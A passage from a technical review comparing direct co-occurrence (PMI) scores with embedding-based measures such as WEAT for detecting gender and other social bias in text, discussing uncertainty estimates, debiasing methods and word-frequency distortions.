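Here ê(w, c) is the value for c in the occupation's vector, scaled to length 1, and g(c) is the average value for c in the scaled vectors of the female words minus the same average for the male words. The similarity score is the sum of g(c) over the word's contexts, weighted by ê(w, c). The context word "commanded" contributes to the score for "captain" only because it is more closely associated with male words than with female ones.

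Some of these contexts are good evidence about the occupation. "Captain Hugh" indicates the captain's gender about as clearly as "he" does, but a direct score misses it because "Hugh" is not an attribute word. Other contexts can mislead. Even if all the obstetricians in a corpus are men, "obstetrician" will appear near "birth", "mother" and "midwife", so its similarity score could lean female while its direct score leans male. That female lean would contaminate a study of who does the job, but it would be a correct result in a study of whether the text links obstetrics with women.

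The diagnosis also covers only the five largest of nearly 200,000 contributions, and Rekabsaz and colleagues don't report what share of the score those five make up. The diagnosis uses cosines between explicit vectors, while the SGNS correlations of 0.55 and 0.59 come from cosines between trained word vectors, which can reflect even more distant associations.

Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, tested this with artificial word pairs. In the first group, the target words had the same contexts. In the second, they had no contexts in common, but their contexts had the same contexts. In the third, they had nothing in common at either level. The paper calls the first kind of overlap first-order and the second kind second-order, so its numbering is one lower than usual. The table gives the average cosine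 between the target words in each group.

| Method | Same contexts | Only the same contexts of contexts | Nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed PPMI | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0 |
| SGNS | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

In an SGNS embedding, "captain" could therefore resemble "he" even if the two shared no contexts. This would happen if "captain" appeared near "commanded" and "he" near "led", and both verbs often appeared near "troops". PPMI cosines would not reflect this connection. The artificial data are an extreme case, since words in real text rarely share all the contexts of their contexts but none of their own contexts. But the result shows that WEAT uses partly different evidence on PPMI rows than on an embedding, even though the formula is the same.

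SGNS cosines match employment better than PPMI cosines do, by 0.12 on the 40 occupations and 0.14 on the 96. This counts against the contamination argument, because SGNS should do worse if distant associations mostly added noise. Perhaps SGNS gains more from smoothing sparse counts than it loses through misleading contexts. If so, sparse counts may partly explain why PPMI similarity scores do badly.

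### Swapping gendered words

Rekabsaz and colleagues also tested how the two kinds of score change as a corpus becomes more balanced. They copied every sentence and replaced each gendered word in the copy with its counterpart, such as "he" with "she". They first added a random half of the copies to the corpus, then all of them, and trained a new SGNS embedding each time.

The first target word, for example, has 12 pairs with "she" and 18 with "he". Adding half of the copies would add about 9 pairs with "she" and 6 with "he", raising the counts to 21 and 24. The totals for "she" and "he" would rise from 2,000 and 6,000 to 5,000 and 7,000, and the direct score would fall from 0.69 to 0.20. With all the copies, the word would have 30 pairs with each, both totals would be 8,000, and the score would be zero.

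The real scores followed this pattern. The similarity scores of gender-neutral occupations changed by 0.037 on average in the first step and 0.012 in the second, and their explicit skip-gram scores changed by 0.044 and 0.016. All ten occupations that the researchers followed individually ended within the range they treat as unbiased under both scores.

They interpret the larger changes as a sign that the direct score is more sensitive to the text, but the difference could be one of scale, because direct scores were also larger to begin with. The average absolute score over the whole vocabulary was 0.047 for the direct score and 0.036 for the similarity score. Relative to these averages, the two steps together changed the similarity score slightly more, by a factor of 1.36 compared with 1.28 for the direct score.

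The experiment also can't separate direct co-occurrence from shared contexts, because the swap balances both. If "commanded" appears near "he" in an original sentence, it appears near "she" in the copy, so it no longer leans male and stops contributing to the score for "captain". The experiment does show that SGNS, when trained on balanced text, did not add a clear gender lean to these ten occupations.

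### Direct and indirect association in ten tests

Apsel and Jones's cognitive science study *Decomposing Implicit Bias in Distributional Semantic Models* (2025) repeated the ten WEATs of Caliskan and colleagues on a web corpus of 67 million words. They replaced the cosine with PPMI for direct association and SOC-PMI for shared contexts. SOC-PMI lists the context words most strongly associated with each of two words and adds up the PMI values of those that appear on both lists.

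The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk for p < 0.05. The last column repeats Caliskan and colleagues' GloVe results, all of which were significant.

| Target words | Attribute words | Direct | Shared contexts | GloVe (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.02* | 1.39* | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.37* | 1.31* | 1.53 |
| White and Black American names, first list | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.92* | 0.91* | 1.41 |
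| White and Black American names, second list | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | 0.82* | 0.54 | 1.50 |
| White and Black American names, second list | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 words each) | 0.63* | −0.18 | 1.28 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 1.67* | 1.40* | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 1.20* | 0.45 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.33* | 0.25 | 1.24 |
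| Mental illness, physical illness | Temporary, permanent | 0.34 | 1.71* | 1.38 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.88* | 0.56 | 1.21 |

Nine of the ten associations are significant in direct co-occurrence and five in shared contexts. Each is significant in at least one of the two, so simple counts are enough to detect all the associations that Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe. The five that are not significant in shared contexts may still exist there, since most of these tests use small word sets. An effect size of 0.45 with eight words in each target set could be a real but modest association.

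The mental illness result is the clearest case of an association that does not appear in direct counts. Words for mental and physical illness both appear near "permanent" words more than near "temporary" ones. But only the words for mental illness share more contexts with "temporary" words than with "permanent" ones. Apsel and Jones suggest that people may express this stereotype indirectly because it is less acceptable to call mental illness unstable outright. However, each target set has only six words, and a few of them could produce the effect for reasons unrelated to stigma.

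Breaking the scores down also shows where a WEAT result comes from. In direct co-occurrence, male names are equally associated with career and family, while female names are much more strongly associated with family than with career. In the tests with names of White and Black Americans, White names have higher PPMI values with both pleasant and unpleasant words, and the direct effect arises because the gap between pleasant and unpleasant is wider for White names. Missing data could contribute to this difference. If many of the Black names are rare in a corpus of this size, more of their word pairs will never occur and will get a PPMI of zero, which would lower both averages and narrow the gap between them.

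Across the ten tests, GloVe's effect sizes have a correlation of about 0.36 with those from direct co-occurrence and 0.61 with those from shared contexts. Ten tests are too few to establish either correlation, and GloVe was trained on a different and far larger corpus. Still, although direct counts reproduce more of the associations than shared contexts do, GloVe's scores don't necessarily come mainly from direct co-occurrence.

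*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different language measures predicted the average response time for each pair of words on the gender and career IAT, using data from 802,070 people. The average correlation with response times was 0.18 for direct co-occurrence measures, 0.22 for count vectors and 0.21 for word2vec. The best result was 0.49 for a direct measure and 0.60 for word2vec, but the researchers tried 360 versions of word2vec and only 60 direct measures, so word2vec had more chances to produce a high correlation.

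Large language models had a higher average correlation of 0.46, but Porshnev and colleagues ignored the signs of the correlations when averaging. For GloVe and the large language models, the sign was the opposite of what the researchers expected, with slower responses to words that were closer together. In the large language models, the distances also largely reflected whether a word was a personal name or a common noun. These correlations are therefore weak evidence about gender bias.

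### Removing indirect bias before training

"Indirect" can also describe an association between two stereotyped words that don't refer to gender. George, Chew and Needell, in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023), give the example of "handsome" and "engineer". If a text uses both words mainly for men, the words will appear together more often than they otherwise would, even if nobody believes that engineers are unusually handsome. Their method, Biased Indirect Relationship Modification (BIRM), corrects the co-occurrence table before GloVe training.

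Suppose "engineer" refers to a man twice as often as to a woman, and "handsome" is three times as likely to describe a male engineer as a female one. If the probability that "handsome" describes a female engineer is p, the overall probability for engineers is ⅔ × 3p + ⅓ × p = 7p/3. With equal numbers of men and women, it would be ½ × 3p + ½ × p = 2p. BIRM would therefore multiply the co-occurrence of the two words by 2p / (7p/3) = 6/7.

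In general, it replaces the probability of a pair (a, b) with

sum of P(a | b, s) × P(s) × P(b)

where s records whether the surrounding words are mostly masculine, mostly feminine or neither. The original probability has P(s | b) in place of P(s), so the change gives b the same mix of masculine and feminine surroundings as the corpus as a whole. To classify the surroundings, BIRM adds up a gender score for each nearby word. That score is the direct PMI score multiplied by a constant, with fixed values for explicitly gendered words such as "he" and "she".

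George and colleagues trained GloVe ten times on a web corpus with each of three treatments: no change, BIRM, and swapping gendered words in the text. The last three rows of the table use stereotypically masculine adjectives, such as "tough" and "forceful", and feminine ones, such as "sentimental" and "sympathetic", in place of gendered words. The figures are median WEAT effect sizes.

| Target words | Attribute words | No change | Swapped words | BIRM |
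|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.90 | −0.73 | 0.20 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.89 | −0.62 | 0.24 |
| Male names, female names | Career, home | 1.77 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Masculine and feminine professions | Adjectives | 1.14 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Adjectives | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.14 |
| Science, arts | Adjectives | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Swapping gendered words reverses the first two associations but barely affects the last three. "Tough engineer" contains no gendered word, so the swap leaves it unchanged. A corpus with balanced pronouns can therefore still contain stereotyped associations that a direct score between an occupation and "she" or "he" would not detect.

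The negative values are surprising because balanced text should give scores near zero. One possible reason is that a WEAT effect size can be large even when the remaining differences in cosine similarity are tiny.

BIRM lowers the professions score by 29% and the other two adjective scores by 13% and 11%. The ranges for those last two over the ten training runs overlap considerably with the ranges for unmodified GloVe. The remaining association might have nothing to do with gender. George and colleagues point out that "carpenter" may be closer to "strong" than to "emotional" just because of what carpenters do.

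That explanation doesn't apply in a test with invented words. The researchers added 32,000 sentences with invented adjectives and nouns to 3 million real ones. Each invented word appeared three times as often with one pronoun as with the other. Pairs of words that leaned toward the same pronoun appeared together 100 times each, compared with 60 times for pairs that leaned toward different pronouns. Within these sentences, a correction based on the actual pronouns would make the two kinds of pair equally common. But BIRM lowered the median effect size between adjectives and nouns only from 2.00 to 1.41. BIRM can therefore leave a large effect size even when the whole association comes from gendered usage, so its modest results on real words don't show that most of those associations are free of gender bias.

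## Comparison with census data and ratings, and the uncertainty of each score

Rekabsaz and colleagues compared their scores with one kind of outside evidence, women's share of each job. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* adds personal names, people's ratings of words and a second corpus, and gives the direct score a confidence interval. The goal was to learn whether counts track gender differences about as well as embeddings do, not to find the most accurate method.

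### Occupations, names and ratings

The corpora are the 2014 Wikipedia text and a collection of film and television subtitles with 2.4 billion words. The researchers computed each word's direct PMI score and its single-word WEAT scores from GloVe and SGNS vectors. All three methods used the same window and attribute words.

The scores were compared with the percentage of women in 44 US occupations in 2015, and with the percentage of women among people with each of 50 androgynous names in the 1990 US census. They were also compared with the Glasgow Norms, in which people rated words on a seven-point scale from very feminine to very masculine. About 4,650 of the rated words occur in each corpus. The table gives Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

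| Corpus | Compared with | PMI | GloVe | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | Occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | Names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | Ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

No method consistently does best, which fits the earlier results on 96 occupations, where direct PMI scores and SGNS cosines did about equally well. But 44 occupations are too few to rule out a real difference between methods, since the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.69 runs from 0.49 to 0.82. The ratings cover far more words, so GloVe's lower correlations with the ratings are unlikely to be due to chance.

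The gap between SGNS and PMI is widest for occupations in the subtitles, where SGNS reaches 0.79 and PMI 0.66. The gap has a p-value of about 0.08 if the two scores correlate with each other at 0.7, and about 0.04 if they correlate at 0.8. Neither p-value is strong evidence, because this gap was picked as the widest of many in the table.

The study also computed weighted correlations, in which words with uncertain scores count for less. For occupations in the subtitles, weighting raises the PMI correlation to 0.81 and the SGNS correlation to 0.89. Much of PMI's shortfall therefore seems to come from occupations with low co-occurrence counts. Subtitle lines are short, so an occupation seldom appears in the same line as "she" or "he".

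For the ratings on Wikipedia, however, weighting lowers the PMI correlation from 0.50 to 0.44 and raises the SGNS correlation to 0.66. These changes are hard to interpret because each method has its own weights. The PMI weights come from the counts, so a few very common words can dominate the result. The embedding weights depend on how much a word's score varies between attribute words, which is less closely related to how common the word is.

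### Two scores can match the census and not each other

Similar correlations with an outside measure say little about whether two scores agree on individual words. If the scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with that measure, the correlation between them can lie anywhere in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

For PMI and SGNS on the Wikipedia occupations, the range is −0.03 to 1.00, so the two scores could rank the occupations almost identically, or they could be unrelated and each capture a different part of the employment pattern. The lower end is unlikely for scores from the same text, but the table doesn't rule it out. For the names, the range is 0.20 to 1.00.

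In the subtitles, the direct score for "evil" leans male, while its embedding score leans female. The direct score means that "evil" makes up a larger share of the words near male attribute words than of those near female ones. The embedding score could reflect contexts that "evil" shares with female attribute words, perhaps words such as "witch", but the score doesn't identify them. It could also reflect word frequency, which Valentini and colleagues found to affect embedding scores.

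A constant shift in the embedding scores, like the one smoothing causes, could also produce such disagreements without changing the correlations. A good correlation with the census is therefore not enough to establish which words lean female.

### A confidence interval from four counts

In an earlier draft of the study, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, arrange the counts behind the direct score in a table. These are the counts for the first target word from the earlier examples:

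| | Target word | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with "she" | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |
| Pairs with "he" | 18 | 5,982 | 6,000 |

The score divides each count in the first column by its row total. Since the target word makes up a tiny part of each row, dividing by the count for other words gives almost the same answer:

score = ln [ (12/2,000) / (18/6,000) ] = 0.693

log odds ratio = ln [ (12/1,988) / (18/5,982) ] = 0.696

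The approximation is useful because statisticians have a standard error for the log odds ratio. If co-occurrences happen independently and each is rare, a count n has a variance of about n. Taking the logarithm divides a small change in the count by n, and so divides the variance by n², which leaves 1/n. The log odds ratio adds and subtracts the logarithms of four counts, so their variances add up:

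standard error = √(1/12 + 1/18 + 1/1,988 + 1/5,982) ≈ √(1/12 + 1/18) = 0.37

The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.04 to 1.42. It includes zero, so although the target word is twice as likely near "she" as near "he", 30 co-occurrences are slightly too few to rule out that the word leans toward neither. With 14 and 21 co-occurrences, the same score would be just significant.

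| Target word | With "she" | With "he" | Score | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 12 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.37 | −0.04 to 1.42 | 0.06 |
| First word, ten times the text | 120 | 180 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.46 to 0.92 | < 0.001 |
| Second word | 3 | 18 | −0.69 | 0.62 | −1.92 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Third word, 0.5 added to each count | 0.5 | 18.5 | −2.51 | 1.43 | −5.32 to 0.30 | 0.08 |

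The approximation fails for the third word, in the last row. This word never occurs with "she", so its standard error comes almost entirely from the added constant. A constant of 0.01 would give a standard error of 10 and a p-value of about 0.5. An exact calculation needs no constant. A quarter of all pairs with "she" or "he" contain "she", so if the word had no lean, the chance of all 18 of its pairs being with "he" would be 0.75¹⁸, or 0.6%. A two-sided exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The text therefore contains good evidence of a male lean, which the formula fails to detect.

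### Noise and inflation in rare pairs

A single PMI value also has a standard error. Fan (2026), in *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings*, derives its variance:

variance ≈ 1/n(w, c) − 1/n(w) − 1/n(c) + 2n(w, c) / (n(w) × n(c)) − 1/N

For the first target word and "she", this gives a standard error of 0.28, nearly all of it due to the count of 12 co-occurrences and very little to how common each word is separately. The second target word has the same number of expected pairs with "she" but only 3 actual ones, so its standard error is 0.57. Scores are therefore noisier for pairs that occur less often than chance predicts than for pairs that occur more often.

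Fan checked the formula on simulated text. The observed standard errors were 85–90% of the predicted ones for unrelated words and 68–83% for associated words. Fan attributes the gap to approximation error, but it probably has a simpler cause. The formula listed for the simulation adds 1/n(w) and 1/n(c), whereas the derivation subtracts them. If two unrelated words each occur in 5% of the text windows, this difference alone would make the observed error 91% of the predicted one. For two words that each occur in 10% of windows and occur together twice as often as chance predicts, the figure would be 69%. The derived formula is therefore probably more accurate than the simulation suggests.

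PMI scores for rare pairs are inflated as well as noisy. Suppose two unrelated words are expected to co-occur 0.1 times by chance. Most such pairs never occur in the corpus, but a pair that occurs once gets a PMI of ln 10 = 2.3. Out of 10,000 such pairs, about 950 would occur at least once, and all of them would look strongly associated. Confidence intervals do little to identify these false associations, because the interval for a single co-occurrence runs from about 0.3 to 4.3, which excludes zero.

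The contrast between "nurture", which has a significant female lean in Wikipedia, and "nourish", which has no significant lean, also depends on word counts. "Nourish" is about a quarter as common, so its standard error should be roughly twice as large. The difference between the two scores needs its own test, because one result can be significant and the other not even when the verbs' leans don't differ significantly. If the standard errors were 0.1 and 0.2, the difference of 0.43 would have a standard error of 0.22 and fall just short of significance.

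### Are co-occurrences independent?

The interval treats 12 co-occurrences as 12 independent pieces of evidence, but they are often not independent. "She said her sister was a nurse" mentions one nurse but adds three co-occurrences, because it contains three female attribute words. A long article about one female nurse can add dozens. Fan accepts that natural text violates the independence assumption and writes that a more rigorous treatment would have to consider dependence within documents.

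If the pairs come in groups of four that always share a gender, 12 and 18 pairs carry only as much information as 3 and 4.5 independent pairs, so the standard error doubles from 0.37 to 0.75. With 120 and 180 pairs, the interval would widen from 0.46–0.92 to 0.23–1.16, which still excludes zero. Strong results from large counts should remain significant under moderate grouping, but a p-value of 0.03 from a few dozen pairs is weak evidence.

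Weighting pairs by distance causes the opposite error and can make the interval too wide. For example, 12 pairs that each get a weight of 1/4 add up to a count of 3, so the formula gives a variance of 1/3. The correct figure is 1/12, because the text contains 12 pairs.

Resampling whole documents avoids both problems. A program draws documents at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original corpus, then adds up their counts and recalculates the score. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of scores that accounts for grouping within documents. For a direct score, this takes little computation because each document contributes only four numbers. The method requires a record of which sentences belong to the same article. The Wikipedia study discarded that information when it made every sentence a separate document.

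### Tests that change the attribute words

The usual tests for embeddings keep the text fixed and vary the word lists. WEAT's p-value comes from reshuffling the target words. A single target word can't be reshuffled, so researchers shuffle the attribute words between the female and male lists instead. They recalculate the score after each shuffle and count how often it is at least as far from zero as the original. A bootstrap draws words from each list with replacement and uses the standard deviation of the resulting scores as the standard error.

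The Wikipedia study applied the shuffling test to the SGNS scores of the androgynous names and the log-odds test to their PMI scores, and corrected both sets of p-values for the number of names. Most of the PMI scores differed significantly from zero in the log-odds test, but only the highest SGNS score did in the shuffling test, even at the 10% level.

An invented example shows how the shuffling test can miss a consistent difference. These are a name's cosines with three pairs of attribute words:

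| Pair | Female word | Male word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| sister, brother | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| female, male | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The name is closer to the female word in every pair, by the same amount. But names are much closer to family words than to "female" and "male", so a random split that puts "sister" and "brother" on the same side produces a difference larger than 0.05. Of the 20 ways to divide the six words into two groups of three, 14 give a difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 0.70. Swapping words only within pairs would remove this noise, but three pairs are too few for that test to reach significance.

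It doesn't follow that counts detect more bias than embeddings, because the two significance tests measure different things. The shuffling test compares the score under the gender labels with the scores from arbitrary divisions of the same words. The log-odds test checks whether the lean could be an accident of which sentences ended up in the corpus. It treats the word lists as fixed, so a tiny p-value doesn't show that another list of female words would give the same result. It also becomes very sensitive in a large corpus. With 10,000 pairs for each gender, the standard error is 0.014, so a word that is only 3% more likely to appear near female words has a significant lean.

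A researcher can use both approaches on a direct score by calculating the interval from the counts and then repeating the calculation with different attribute words. If each side has only one attribute word, the researcher can calculate only the interval.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that WEAT's test for two sets of target words may overstate the certainty of its results. The test averages each target word's cosines and then treats the averages as exact. If a word's cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1 across eight attribute words per list, the difference between its two averages has a standard error of 0.05, which is as large as many of the scores. They also show that simulated data with no built-in bias can easily produce results similar to published ones.

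Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model that uses the individual cosines to estimate the association for each word and for the whole list. They also add control lists of neutral words and of human attributes that aren't stereotypes, because words about people may be closer to "she" and "he" than other words, whatever their gender associations. On three pre-trained embeddings, the model's intervals were fairly wide, and stereotyped attributes differed only modestly from the controls.

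### Standard errors for trained vectors

Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, calculate standard errors for GloVe from the co-occurrence counts. They hold the context vectors and offset terms fixed, as Brunet and colleagues did to estimate the influence of documents. Each word vector is then the solution of a weighted regression that predicts the logarithms of the word's counts, and regression theory gives its variance:

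Σ = σ² × [sum of f(n(w, c)) × c cᵀ]⁻¹

Here σ² is the weighted sum of squared errors, divided by the number of different context words minus the number of dimensions. To get the uncertainty of a WEAT score, a program draws random vectors from a normal distribution with this variance and recalculates the score for each draw. In American texts from 1900 to 1999, the uncertainty of a word's vector fell steadily as the word's frequency rose.

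The GloVe standard error measures how badly a word's vector fits its co-occurrence counts, so it has a different meaning from the standard error for log odds. In the earlier example with one-number vectors, a word co-occurs 20 times with one context and 5 times with another. Its best vector, 2.30, is 0.69 below the logarithm of the first count and 0.69 above the logarithm of the second, which gives a standard error of 0.69. With counts of 200 and 50, the standard error would be the same, whereas a log-odds standard error would shrink by a factor of about three. More text reduces the GloVe standard error mainly because the word then appears in more contexts.

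Resampling documents can give larger or smaller uncertainties than the method of Vallebueno and colleagues. When documents are resampled, a rare word that many documents use in the same way looks stable even if its vector fits poorly, while a common word concentrated in a few documents looks unstable even if its vector fits well. Vallebueno and colleagues recommend their method for significance tests and resampling for checking how much a result depends on particular documents. But resampling seems the better choice for a researcher who wants to generalise to newspaper articles outside the corpus, because that researcher can't hold the corpus fixed.

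For SGNS, Fan splits the variance of a PMI value recovered from the trained vectors into two parts:

variance ≈ e^(−PMI) / (N × P(w) × P(c)) + C/k

The first term comes from the limited amount of text. The second comes from random choices in training and shrinks as k, the number of noise words per real pair, increases. C is an unknown constant for each pair.

To test this, Fan trained 90 embeddings with 100 dimensions on the Brown Corpus, about a million words of American English, using six values of k and 15 random seeds for each. Adding log k to a dot product should recover the PMI, but the average estimate differed significantly from the PMI in 104 of 108 tests. The best linear fit was

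dot product + log k ≈ 0.71 × PMI + 1.57 × log k + 1.57

The theory predicts coefficients of 1, 0 and 0, because log k already appears on the left side of the equation, but Fan compares the three coefficients with 1, 1 and 0. The dot products themselves rose by 0.57 log k when they should have fallen by log k, so the theory fails by more than Fan describes. Because the averages were so far off, Fan could not test how the variance splits. Repeated runs on one corpus would in any case show only the part of the variance that comes from training.

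The log k term and the constant cancel in a difference between "she" and "he", leaving only the factor of 0.71, which would reduce a direct score of 0.69 to 0.49. This is weak evidence about bias scores because the factor has a standard error of 0.13, many of the tested pairs are function words such as "of" and "the", and the corpus is about a thousandth the size of the Wikipedia text. The embeddings' accuracy on analogy questions was also below 2%.

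### PMI and WEAT in Caribbean newspapers

Uncertainty matters most in small and noisy collections. *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) used both PMI and WEAT on about 13,000 issues of English-language Caribbean newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries. Software had converted the scanned pages to text with many errors. A misspelt word gets its own row in a count matrix, so its co-occurrences are not counted for the correct spelling. In the SGNS embedding chosen for the study, 64% of 110 common misspellings were among the five nearest neighbours of the correct word. Such neighbours could help a researcher merge the spellings before counting.

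Their PMI score uses only the adjectives that describe a person, rather than every word in a context window. One program finds all the mentions of each person, including pronouns in later sentences, and a list of keywords sorts the people by gender and race. Another program then collects the adjectives that describe them. An adjective's gender score is its PMI with women minus its PMI with men. The score therefore depends on the programs that identify people. In a hand check of 56 cases, the keywords assigned the right gender and race about 80% of the time. Many of the entities labeled as women were ships, which the newspapers called "she".

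By this measure, "brave" and "ingenious" were associated more with white men, and "beautiful" and "pretty" more with white women. "Elderly" was strongly associated with non-white women. In the WEAT analysis, women were closer than men to words for manual labour, the reverse of the result for a modern news embedding.

These findings don't show whether PMI and WEAT agree. The PMI scores are for single adjectives, while the WEAT analysis compared word lists for concepts such as career and family. The two analyses also measured race differently. The WEAT analysis used the names of African, Caribbean and European countries because the researchers knew of no list of common non-white names from the period.

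Borenstein and colleagues also trained a separate embedding for each of three periods and found that the association of gender with family versus career grew stronger over time. The number of issues also grew, from 1,886 in the earliest period to 7,453 in the latest. More text makes vectors less noisy, which can raise a WEAT effect size even if usage stays the same.

The PMI scores have a similar problem with small groups. The newspapers contain 387,292 mentions of people classified as men, but only 4,543 of non-white men and 1,548 of non-white women. If an adjective appeared with four mentions from each of the last two groups, it would be nearly three times as common for the women, with a score of 1.08, but the 95% interval would run from −0.31 to 2.46. Even that interval could be too narrow, because advertisements make up a large part of these newspapers, and the same woman could be counted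 four times if an advertisement ran for four weeks.

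## Word frequency as a source of apparent bias

A direct score adjusts for how common the target word and the attribute words are, but a cosine between word vectors does not. A score based on cosines can therefore lean towards women or men because of word frequency, even if the text uses the target word in the same way for both.

### Equal associations, unequal cosines

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove this for one pair of attribute words, x and y, such as "she" and "he". They call a target word w unbiased if the matrix that the embedding fits has the same value for w and x as for w and y. For SGNS, this means that w has the same PMI with x as with y, so the direct score is zero. The proof has four steps.

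1. If the factorisation is exact, the dot product of w's word vector with a context vector equals the value in the matrix. Its dot products with the context vectors of x and y are therefore equal.
2. If every context vector is the same multiple of that word's own word vector, the dot products of w with the word vectors of x and y are equal too. Call their shared value m.
3. A cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, so cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (m / |w|) × (1/|x| − 1/|y|).
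4. According to earlier work, a word's squared vector length is a linear function of the logarithm of its probability. The vectors for x and y then have the same length only if the two words are equally frequent. Otherwise the score is not zero.

Suppose the vector for w has length 2, "she" has length 2, "he" has length 2.5, and m is 1. The cosines with "she" and "he" are 0.25 and 0.20, so the word leans female by 0.05. If m is −1, it leans male by 0.05. If m is 0, the score is zero whatever the frequencies, an exception missing from the proof. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but because the error can go in either direction, it can also hide a real lean.

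The second assumption can't hold exactly for a whole vocabulary. Most pairs of words co-occur less than k times as often as chance predicts, so most dot products would have to be negative, and thousands of vectors can't all point away from each other. The proof shows one way cosines can mislead, but we can't use it to predict how large the error is in a trained embedding.

Ethayarajh and colleagues add that the problem often goes unnoticed in tests of gender, because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. Valentini and colleagues list the frequencies of their sixteen attribute words in Wikipedia:

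| Male word | Occurrences | Female word | Occurrences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 11,815,189 | she | 3,517,570 | 3.4 |
| his | 9,603,118 | her | 3,720,408 | 2.6 |
| him | 1,811,552 | hers | 5,706 | 317 |
| son | 541,828 | daughter | 294,043 | 1.8 |
| man | 443,881 | woman | 236,954 | 1.9 |
| brother | 287,544 | sister | 179,511 | 1.6 |
| male | 181,471 | female | 282,159 | 0.6 |
| boy | 124,326 | girl | 141,616 | 0.9 |

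The widest gap involves "hers". Even the rarest male word, "boy", is more than twenty times as common.

### One word in each target set

The second result of Ethayarajh and colleagues is that WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2 when each target set contains one word, regardless of word frequency. The numerator is the difference between the two words' scores, and the denominator is their standard deviation, which for two numbers is half the size of the difference, so the size cancels.

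"Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man". The effect size is 2 in both cases, and the differences in cosine are 0.021 and 0.071, respectively. In a comparison of "dog" and "cat", a difference of just 0.001 also produces an effect size of 2.

All three results have a p-value of 0, but this is not strong evidence, because two target words can be split in only two ways. The test therefore compares the original result with a single alternative, and the p-value is 0 if the original is larger and 0.5 if it is smaller. WEAT's published tests avoid this extreme case by using at least six words per target set.

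### Wikipedia in random order

Valentini and colleagues first noticed a link between frequency and gender scores in embeddings that other researchers had released. In one set of GloVe vectors, roughly the 3,000 most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the 100 most frequent words leaned strongly male. GloVe and SGNS vectors that the team trained on Wikipedia showed similar patterns.

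The apparent bias could have been real, since common words might share more contexts with "he" than with "she". To test this, the researchers shuffled all the words of Wikipedia. This kept each word's frequency but made its neighbours random, so an accurate measure should have found no bias. They shuffled the text five times, trained GloVe and SGNS on each version, and averaged each word's five scores.

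With both GloVe and SGNS, the average lean towards male grew with the frequency of the target word. To measure the size of the lean, the researchers grouped words by frequency and divided each group's mean score by its standard deviation. The effects were large for words with about 10,000 or more occurrences, which number about 11,800, or 5% of the vocabulary. Among rare words, GloVe gave a female lean on average and SGNS a slight male one.

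A large effect by this measure means most words in a group have associations in the same direction. The differences in cosine can still be small, as they can with WEAT's effect size, which is a different quantity. Averaging five runs also makes the effect look larger because it removes noise from the standard deviation.

The direct PMI score showed no clear trend with frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, but it leaned slightly male throughout. Part of this lean may come from taking logarithms of small counts. If chance predicts 7 co-occurrences with female words and 20 with male ones, random variation lowers the average logarithm of the smaller count by more, which shifts the score about 0.05 towards male. This shift would almost vanish for common words, so it can't explain a lean at every frequency.

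The only real difference between the genders left in the shuffled text is that male words are more common. Valentini and colleagues consider this a bias in itself, but one that researchers can measure by counting words. A score meant to describe the contexts of "nurse" should not change because "he" is a common word.

### Training or cosine?

The shuffled text has no meaningful contexts, so the distortion must come from word frequencies combined with the method. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the cosine formula. In a follow-up, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) replaced the cosine with a measure based on the straight-line distance between vectors. Similarity still depended on frequency, so they concluded that the choice of cosine was not the cause.

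Straight-line distance depends on vector length, though, which depends on frequency, so this test was likely to find an effect anyway. Their stronger evidence comes from a principal component analysis of the vectors after scaling them all to length 1. The top two components were closely related to word frequency, even more so in the shuffled text than in the original. Frequency therefore affects the directions of the vectors as well as their lengths.

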